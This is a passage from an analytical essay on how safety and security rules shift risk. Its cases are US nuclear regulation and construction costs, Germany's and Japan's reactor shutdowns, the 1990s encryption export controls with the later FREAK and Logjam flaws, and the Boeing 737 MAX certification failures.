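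The American rule falls somewhere between these two. Under its definition of ALARA, operators must weigh the cost of an improvement against its benefits. In 1975 the NRC also decided that equipment to reduce a reactor's releases was worth installing if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is, for example, one millirem to each of 1,000 people.) Using the estimate of cancer risk above, that limit comes to about $2 million per death prevented. The example shows how a vague standard could use up every saving, but not that ALARA did so in practice.

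### Changing the design during construction

Until 1989 an American power company needed one permit to start building a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The NRC could change its requirements between the two, and the company then had to redesign parts of a plant it had already begun to build. A federal database of plant costs, last updated in 1988, listed several causes of rising costs: rapid growth in safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, rework, and managers preoccupied with inspections. It also listed engineering drawings that were finished too late, which was at least partly the industry's own fault.

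Delay is expensive even when nobody is working, because interest builds up on the company's debt. At 10 per cent a year, a $2 billion loan grows to $3.2 billion in five years. In 1985 the NRC restricted its own power to order changes whose benefits did not justify their cost, but American companies had already stopped ordering reactors.

### What drove up the cost

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, compiles the construction costs of 107 American plants. Engineers usually expect the cost of a plant to fall by a few per cent each time the industry's total capacity doubles. In the United States it rose by about 115 per cent with each doubling, enough to turn a $1 billion plant into a $2.15 billion one. Costs rose even among plants of the same design, and in three of the four most common designs the first plant was the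 cheapest.

To find out why, Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of one standard design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. New safety rules and bad planning both added to this work, but the accounts don't show how much each contributed. Workers also installed steel and concrete more slowly. Productivity fell five to six times as fast on nuclear sites as in American construction generally, with a steep drop after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Interviews with workers suggested that they got nothing done during 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded, or crews had conflicting schedules.

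Eash-Gates and colleagues looked only at the containment building when they estimated how much of the cost increase was due to regulation. This airtight steel and concrete structure stops radioactive material escaping in an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work, about 30 per cent to research and redesign, and the remaining 40 per cent or so to worsening performance on site, which no rule had directly required.

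The 30 per cent attributed to regulation is a share of the rise in the cost of the containment building, whose direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. Safety also influenced the other 70 per cent of the increase. For example, the newer design relies on natural air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency, which required a steel shell five times as thick. The manufacturer wanted the building to be simpler to construct as well as safer. The split between causes also depends on the researchers' judgement about why work slowed down. Thirty per cent is probably a low estimate of the effect of safety rules on the containment building, and nobody has a reliable figure for a whole plant.

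Comparisons between countries also suggest that regulation was only part of the problem. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many of the others, and in some countries and periods they fell. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the comparison ignored problems with the French data and used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. That is a serious omission because delay, one of the main complaints, adds to interest. Even so, the American increase stands out, and ALARA alone can't explain it because other countries adopted the same principle. How American regulators applied their rules and how American companies managed construction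 may have mattered more.

Three Mile Island can't have started the rise in costs either. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs had turned from falling to rising by the late 1960s and 1970s. But the accident probably made matters much worse for the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

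Regulation therefore explains a substantial but unmeasured part of the American increase, and poor management and low productivity explain much of the rest. These problems have continued in recent projects. Builders at two American sites poured concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assume. The owners of one of those projects, in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Even a magazine article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, attributes recent overruns to a mixture of regulation, design choices and mismanagement. It concludes that at these construction costs, nuclear power could not compete even if fossil fuels were taxed for the damage they do.

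### Germany's phase-out

The best evidence on what replaces nuclear power comes from countries that closed working reactors. We can learn from these closures how much harm the replacement does, but they can't be blamed on ordinary safety rules. Germany's decision to close its reactors, for example, was political.

Germany had seventeen reactors in early 2011. An earlier government had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the newest. That March, an earthquake and tsunami led to a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans joined protests against nuclear power. Within months, the government returned to the 2022 date and permanently closed eight reactors. Two more closed by the end of 2017.

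Without the nuclear closures, German coal use would have fallen, because Germany was building wind and solar power very quickly. Instead, coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, so a simple before-and-after comparison would miss the effect of the closures. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated this effect in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model to predict each power plant's hourly output from factors such as electricity demand, weather and fuel prices, then ran it with and without the closed reactors and treated the difference as the effect of the phase-out.

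The phase-out removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they otherwise would have, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, or about 21 for each terawatt-hour of nuclear power lost. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths, which they valued at $7.9 million each.

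These deaths were estimated from emissions and earlier research on the health effects of pollution, since nobody can identify the individual victims. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Deaths still account for most of the cost, so the earlier death toll may be too high. The benefits of closing the reactors were a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store. Jarvis and colleagues think policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to believe these benefits outweighed the costs.

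The closures also increased annual operating profits at German coal plants by about $700 million, but the plants' owners did not bring this about through regulatory capture. The four companies that owned the reactors also had many fossil-fuel plants, and they opposed the phase-out, though the extra profits may have softened their opposition. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the policy. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that the policy was popular partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can rarely trace a death from pollution to a particular power station. For much the same reason, the FDA gets more blame for approving bad drugs than for delaying good ones.

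### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's shutdown was partly political and partly regulatory. Every reactor had stopped by May 2012. Two restarted that July but stopped again in September 2013. No reactor ran again until August 2015, when the first one restarted under a new regulator's stricter standards. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, which had relied on nuclear power for 28 per cent of its electricity, and by 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had relied on it for 3 per cent.

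*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used these regional differences, in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014, to estimate whether higher prices killed people by discouraging them from heating their homes. A 10 per cent rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3 per cent, and people responded more strongly in winter than in summer. One day below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.7 per cent compared with a day at 15 to 19°C, and the effect was larger when electricity was more expensive. Prices made no clear difference to deaths in milder weather, as one would expect if unheated homes were the cause.

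Neidell and colleagues attributed 320 deaths a year to higher prices, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities contained 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths. By comparison, one projection is that Fukushima's radiation will eventually cause 130 deaths, and the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232.

Radiation and evacuation together account for 1,362 deaths, slightly more than the 1,280 attributed to higher electricity prices in the cities studied. Higher prices killed more people than the accident only if the result also applies to the rest of Japan, where homes and weather may differ. Some of the price increase would probably have happened anyway, because oil was expensive in those years. Prices in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, still rose by 14 per cent. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra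 air pollution.

An American case comes closer to showing that safety regulation itself led coal to replace nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, the NRC inspected reactors more intensively, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut down two large nuclear plants over safety problems. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants made up for the lost power and that particle pollution rose nearby. But this harm has to be weighed against any accidents the repairs prevented.

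### The case for strict rules

Nuclear reactors have killed far fewer people than coal, but they were strictly regulated. Cheaper reactors with weaker rules might have had more accidents, so we can't assume a larger, less regulated industry would have been as safe.

Past accidents suggest that some of the expensive protection was worth having. About half of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building, and its fallout spread across much of Europe. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Weak regulation therefore led to the accident, and so to the evacuation deaths and the shutdown.

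The German study gives another reason to prevent accidents. The meltdown in Japan led to the closure of reactors 9,000 kilometres away, and the resulting pollution may have killed more people each year than the radiation will in total. If one accident can turn voters against nuclear power in several countries, strict rules may protect the industry as well as the people who live near its plants.

This argument supports rules that prevent meltdowns. It does much less to justify ALARA, which mostly deals with the small doses that workers and neighbours receive when a plant is running normally.

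### Reforms since 2024

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which reduced fees for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model.

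In the summer of 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reports that the legal dose limits would stay the same. Below those limits, operators would follow a "graded approach", taking stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA. The NRC was still preparing to do the same at the end of August, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*.

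Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. A graded rule does have a clearer stopping point, but operators would have less reason to keep doses well below the limit. Pappas warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive more radiation than they do now. The NRC replies that the limits are far below the levels associated with health effects, but this won't reassure anyone who accepts the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even small doses carry some risk.

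Nieh expects little change at existing plants but thinks companies designing smaller reactors could move faster. The savings may be modest, because abolishing ALARA would not fix missing tools, unfinished drawings or badly scheduled crews. The evidence that these problems made American reactors expensive is stronger than the evidence against ALARA.

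## Encryption export controls: a security rule that left weak software behind

American controls on the export of encryption made the products they covered less secure, unlike nuclear safety rules, which may have led power companies to burn more coal but didn't make reactors more dangerous. The government wanted foreigners to use encryption that its intelligence agencies could break, so software companies built a deliberately weak setting into their products, and Americans used those products too. The government removed most of the controls in 2000, but millions of web servers still offered the weak setting in 2015.

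### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. An eavesdropper who has no better method must try the keys one by one.

Until the 1970s, American cryptography was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that the best techniques were secret and used mostly by soldiers, diplomats and spies. The government therefore put encryption on its list of munitions, and kept it there after banks and other businesses began to need it. Companies needed a licence from the State Department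 to export encryption products.

Export law gave officials a lot of freedom. The State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse a licence on broad grounds of national interest, even if a foreign company already sold an equivalent product. Companies could not challenge its decisions in court. No law restricted the encryption that Americans could buy or use at home. The government used export law again in June 2026, against two AI models.

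The National Research Council committee, which studied the controls for Congress, identified two purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption, because the NSA can't read a message that a foreign government has encrypted well. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose much of their access. The second was to monitor the industry. Companies had to show the government any encryption product they wanted to export, and the government could then press for changes.

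### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the government reached an agreement with a software trade association that mass-market programs could come off the munitions list if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. It also set a limit of 512 bits for the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because an attacker can break them without trying every possibility. Banks could export encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and American companies could usually get licences to use stronger products in their foreign offices.

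The committee could find no analysis behind the figure of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. It soon proved too low. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to decrypt an order form that someone had sent through Netscape's web browser as a challenge, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The following January, an MIT student did the same in the same time with one $83,000 computer. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

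### How the limit reached American users

American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. A company could sell a version with strong encryption at home and one with weak encryption elsewhere, but it then had to market, support and maintain two products. Few companies had enough American customers asking for strong encryption to make this worthwhile.

Netscape sold a version of its browser with strong encryption in shops and offered a weaker version online, where foreigners could download it. Because downloading was more convenient, far more Americans had the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected many would not bother.

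Some companies removed security features altogether. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of people logging in to a network, also contained a small amount of code for encrypting messages. To avoid breaking the export rules, most sites that distributed it stripped out all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. The rules exempted products that only checked identities, but many companies didn't know this or didn't trust the exemption.

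The committee concluded that the controls had weakened many products on sale in the United States. The FBI, which supported restrictions on encryption, told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of American sales. The controls reduced the danger to Americans from foreign enemies whose messages the NSA could not read, but increased the danger that someone would steal Americans' data, which Graham and Wiener call risk substitution.

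### Did the controls help the intelligence agencies?

The export controls probably worked for a while. The committee found that they had appreciably slowed the use of encryption abroad. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies sold general-purpose programs with encryption built in. Separate encryption programs were available on the internet, but people used them less because they were inconvenient.

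The size of the effect is much harder to estimate. Encryption was not widely used even in the United States, where anyone could legally buy it, so some of the foreign traffic the NSA could read would have been unencrypted without the controls. The controls also did not affect some of the most important targets, since major powers designed their own encryption. The public can't weigh what the NSA learned, because that is secret.

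### Lost sales and foreign rivals

The industry complained mainly that it was losing business. One trade association cited a survey that found $160 million of known losses in 1993. Another estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk, and a group of computer companies put the potential loss by 2000 at up to $60 billion a year in sales of computer systems alone. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market even to within a factor of 100. It thought the lowest plausible figure was a few hundred million dollars a year.

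The estimates varied so much partly because people disagreed about what counted as a lost sale. Suppose a foreign bank rejects a $1 million office system whose encryption accounts for $20,000 of the price. The loss is $1 million if the bank rejected the system because its encryption was weak, and nothing if the bank would have chosen a cheaper rival anyway. The bank may never explain its choice. The larger figures also came from organisations lobbying against the controls, which counted revenue at risk instead of revenue lost.

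The government's evidence was no better. Officials said they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Companies replied that they did not apply when officials had informally told them they would be refused, and that the official figures left out the months of negotiation beforehand. Some firms criticised the system only in confidence because they feared being refused their next licence. The controls were a barrier to entry as well as a cost to exporters, because small companies had no specialist lawyers and so had the most trouble with the system. The committee thought these companies were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

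Critics also warned that development would move abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to write encryption software, which might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export. An American firm could also legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would then add the encryption. A survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996.

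Many of the foreign products were poor, however. The committee looked at the manuals for some of them and found that one British product accepted a key of a single character. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. When the government began to relax the controls, American companies had mostly not yet lost the market to foreign rivals. The forecast that they would was reasonable, because customers rarely replace software once their whole organisation depends on it, but there was much stronger evidence that Americans were getting weaker products.

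### Why the government gave way

The committee recommended in 1996 that American policy promote the widespread use of cryptography. According to Tech Monitor, the committee wanted the government to make 56-bit products easy to export and to raise the limit periodically as technology improved.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) describes how the government then relaxed the rules. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient system. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years. Under key recovery, a third party would keep a spare key that the police could obtain. Businesses and privacy groups objected, and the government dropped the condition in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products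 with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

Several pressures had built up by then. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were increasingly able to supply it. Bills to loosen the controls had support in Congress, although two House committees rewrote one to be much more restrictive. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, had sued, arguing that the controls restricted his freedom of speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, though other courts had rejected similar arguments. The record doesn't show which pressure mattered most.

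### The weak setting in 2015

When a browser makes a secure connection to a website, the two computers first agree on a method of encryption. They are supposed to choose the strongest one that both support. The standard for doing this is called TLS, which replaced an earlier one called SSL. To comply with the export rules, the designers of SSL and the first version of TLS included several "export-grade" methods with deliberately weak keys. These let an American server with strong encryption communicate with a browser abroad that had only weak encryption.

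The next version of TLS dropped the export-grade methods, and the main browsers stopped requesting them. But the code stayed in the software libraries that programmers use to build browsers and servers, and many websites left the methods switched on. An operator who switched them off would notice no benefit and might lose a few visitors with very old browsers.

A weak encryption method can endanger people who would never choose it. A browser and a website have to agree on a method before encryption can protect their connection, so an attacker who controls part of the network between them can interfere with the choice. If the website still accepts the weak method and a flaw lets the attacker steer the browser into it, they may end up using it even though both support something stronger, and the connection will still look secure to the user.

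Researchers disclosed two such flaws in 2015. *A Messy State of the Union*, by Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), describes the first, FREAK, which depended on both programming mistakes in browsers and servers that accepted export-grade keys. Most mobile browsers and most desktop browsers had the mistakes. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that on 3 March, the day of the announcement, 26.3 per cent of all servers offering secure web connections accepted the weak keys. The share was 36.7 per cent among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, and 9.6 per cent among those of the million most popular websites.

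The second flaw, Logjam, was in the design of TLS itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early 2015 Logjam affected 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the million most popular, and 3.4 per cent of all secure web servers with trusted certificates.

FREAK put some of the government's own websites at risk. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) lists the sites of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA, and the FBI's page for public tips. The designers of the export limits wanted keys that the NSA could break but almost no one else could. After two decades of better computers and mathematics, researchers broke the key for the NSA's public website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

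### How much harm did it do?

These percentages measure how many servers were open to attack, and nobody knows how many people lost data as a result. Virus Bulletin thought FREAK was a poor tool for ordinary criminals, because an attacker had to get between the victim and the website. It would have suited foreign intelligence services better, and they would have had good reason to keep any use of it secret.

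Some web encryption would have become weak even without the export rules. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government able to break one widely shared 1,024-bit setting could eavesdrop on 18 per cent of popular secure sites. The export rules had not required that setting, which had been strong when programmers adopted it. But breaking it would have taken the resources of a large state, whereas a small research team could by then break export-grade keys. The export rules were responsible for exposing sites to these smaller attackers, although programmers and website operators share the blame for leaving the weak methods in place.

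We can't say whether the controls made the United States less safe overall, because that depends on secret intelligence from the 1990s. They did make ordinary users' data less secure, even though their purpose was national security, and they continued to do harm for about 15 years after the government relaxed them. When the FDA speeds up its reviews, the next patients get their drugs sooner, but relaxing the export rules did not change the software that companies had already written to comply with them. The weak methods stayed in each library and server until someone removed them, and no one was responsible for doing that.

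Removing the export-grade methods was not especially difficult. Content delivery networks, which run servers for many websites, could have done it years earlier if anyone had given them a reason to. They accounted for most of the vulnerable servers with trusted certificates, and they began switching the methods off once researchers announced FREAK. Durumeric and colleagues found that the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent in about a week.

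## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

The usual complaint about the Boeing 737 MAX is that officials checked too little, whereas critics of the rules on drugs, reactors and encryption mostly complain that officials demanded too much. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had approved the design in March 2017 after leaving most of the checks to Boeing's employees. But some of the rules were expensive to comply with, and Boeing designed the aircraft to avoid that expense.

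### How the FAA approves an aircraft

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the FAA's standards, and the FAA has to find that it does. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The FAA has never done all of this checking itself. For more than 50 years it has authorised people in the industry to do some of it on its behalf, as regulators in other countries do. It delegates because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers know the product better than any official. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the fullest investigation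 of how the 737 MAX won approval.

Under the present system, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of employees who act for the agency. During the MAX's certification, Boeing paid these employees, then called authorised representatives, but their duty when checking a design was to the FAA. The agency meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items so that its own engineers could concentrate on new or critical ones. On the MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before approval.

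A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the old certificate instead of issuing a new one. The review then covers only the changes and the parts they affect. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. Boeing listed 201 significant differences from the previous model, and in 2012 the FAA decided that the changes must meet current standards.

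But the rule allows exceptions, including where compliance would be impractical. Boeing obtained one for the crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first. New airliner designs had commonly included such a system since 1982, and every other airliner Boeing was selling had one. Boeing argued that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety. Some experts think the system would have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of the two planes that crashed.

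### Why Boeing wanted a small change

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to use up to 15 per cent less fuel. The following spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft but now decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

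Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. The FAA grades training from level A, which may involve no more than reading a bulletin, to level E, which requires a full simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing aimed to design the MAX so that these pilots would need only level B training, which they can complete on a computer. In December 2011 it agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

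The training rule therefore made some safety equipment cost Boeing much more than its price. Suppose a device costs $10 million to add and has a one-in-four chance of triggering simulator training. Its expected cost to Boeing, counting only a $400 million penalty to Southwest, is $110 million. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes the aircraft's speed as a check on the normal instruments. Managers rejected it partly because of its cost and partly because the FAA might have required simulator training for it.

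### The software and what the FAA knew about it

The new engines were too big to hang where the old ones had, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. In some steep manoeuvres, their new position tended to push the nose up, and the control column resisted less as pilots pulled it back. FAA standards require a smooth response, because an aircraft whose nose rises too far can stall and fall. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

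A safety rule led Boeing to install MCAS, the software that later brought down two aircraft. The rule was sensible, but Boeing complied in a dangerous way. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

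In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new would have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative approved the plan.

On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS depended on a single sensor. A few hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

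Boeing denies hiding MCAS and says its staff told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about the software many times and described it as new. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in touch. The panel thought FAA engineers would probably have demanded a closer review if they had understood the whole system. Boeing may therefore have disclosed that MCAS existed without giving any one official enough information to see the danger.

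### The crashes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. Afterwards, their captain reported several warnings but did not mention this step, so the next crew did not know about it.

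Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design, maintenance and training. They identified nine factors and thought the accident might not have happened if any one had been absent, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines three days later. The MAX kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

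Ethiopia's final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, named the repeated action of MCAS as the probable cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents and took part in this inquiry, thought the report left out too much. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the board argued the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Airlines had by then given pilots written instructions, but regulators had not required formal training. The NTSB also concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor. A bird strike would make Boeing's reliance on one sensor look even worse, because birds often hit aircraft.

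### Rules that cost too much and oversight that was too weak

The MAX involved two regulatory problems with opposite remedies. The first was the expense of regulation. Getting a large change approved cost Boeing much more than a small one, which gave the company a reason to keep its changes small or make them sound small. Regulators could weaken this incentive by narrowing the cost gap, either by making full approval cheaper or by examining modified aircraft more thoroughly. The international panel preferred the more thorough examination, and wanted the FAA to consider how each change affects the whole aircraft and its crew.

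The evidence for this problem is much stronger for pilot training than for the type certificate. Boeing probably would have modified the 737 even if certification had been free, because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and required far more engineering. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary asked a range of experts whether a new certificate would have made the aircraft safer, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect". The engineer was right about crew alerts, since Boeing had needed an exception to leave them out. It is less clear that a full review would have caught the fault in MCAS, because the FAA would still have relied on Boeing to explain the software.

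That dependence was the other problem, and cheaper certification would not have solved it. Boeing's authorised representatives noticed some of the dangers. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS, and in 2016 one raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed the 2016 concerns, and the FAA never heard about them. Another representative agreed to wait until 2020 to fix a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors gave conflicting readings. More than 80 per cent of the fleet lacked a working alert, and Boeing did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

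The FAA was poorly equipped to find these problems itself. Government auditors reported in 2015 that it had no adequate way to determine how many staff it needed to supervise delegated work. The problems its inspectors did find were often paperwork errors. More engineers and a duty to report dangers would have helped, but both would have made regulation more expensive.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture, and there is some evidence for this. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The FAA had also expanded delegation on the advice of a committee that one of its managers co-chaired with a Boeing official. But capture does not explain the handling of MCAS very well. Boeing's employees would have had little reason to play down the software in 2013 if they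 had expected the FAA to approve whatever they proposed. The House committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republican members called it "partisan".

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the MAX to argue that industries cannot regulate themselves. It compares Boeing with AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety tests. In both cases, a company's own employees check a product it wants to sell. However, Boeing did not write the FAA's standards and could not drop them, and governments could ground its aircraft. The certification system that failed therefore had safeguards that self-regulation would lack.

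The prospect of losing money did not make Boeing careful enough either. The crashes cost it more than $20 billion, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). That is about 50 times the most it could have owed Southwest. Paying Southwest would have been worthwhile if simulator training cut the chance of such a disaster by two percentage points. Boeing's managers evidently did not think the risk was nearly that large.

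### Aviation's safety record

The MAX was an exception to a very good record. Deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in the two decades before the Lion Air crash. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, with 10.5 million to 11 million American commercial flights a year. The run of years without a major American airline crash ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

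Regulation wasn't the only cause of this record, because engines and instruments also improved and airlines had their reputations to protect. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes because they happened abroad, although the FAA had approved the aircraft. Still, it is hard to believe that airlines and manufacturers would have done as well with no one checking their work. The FAA delegated certification throughout this period, so the record is also evidence that delegation is not always dangerous.

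The system also includes an accident investigator, the NTSB, that is independent of both the FAA and the industry. It publishes its findings, so every airline can learn from another's accident, but it can't make anyone act on them. In 2014, after investigating a battery fire aboard a 787, it reported that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. Less than three years later, the FAA approved the MAX after Boeing had made a similar mistake with MCAS.

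### Reforms and the return of delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the controls without the pilot's command. The FAA individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act for the agency, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The law also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew alerting system. Two versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and in 2022 Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

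The FAA let the MAX fly again after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software and pilot training. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft and began issuing them itself, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In May 2022 it renewed Boeing's wider authority to act on its behalf, but for three years instead of the usual five.

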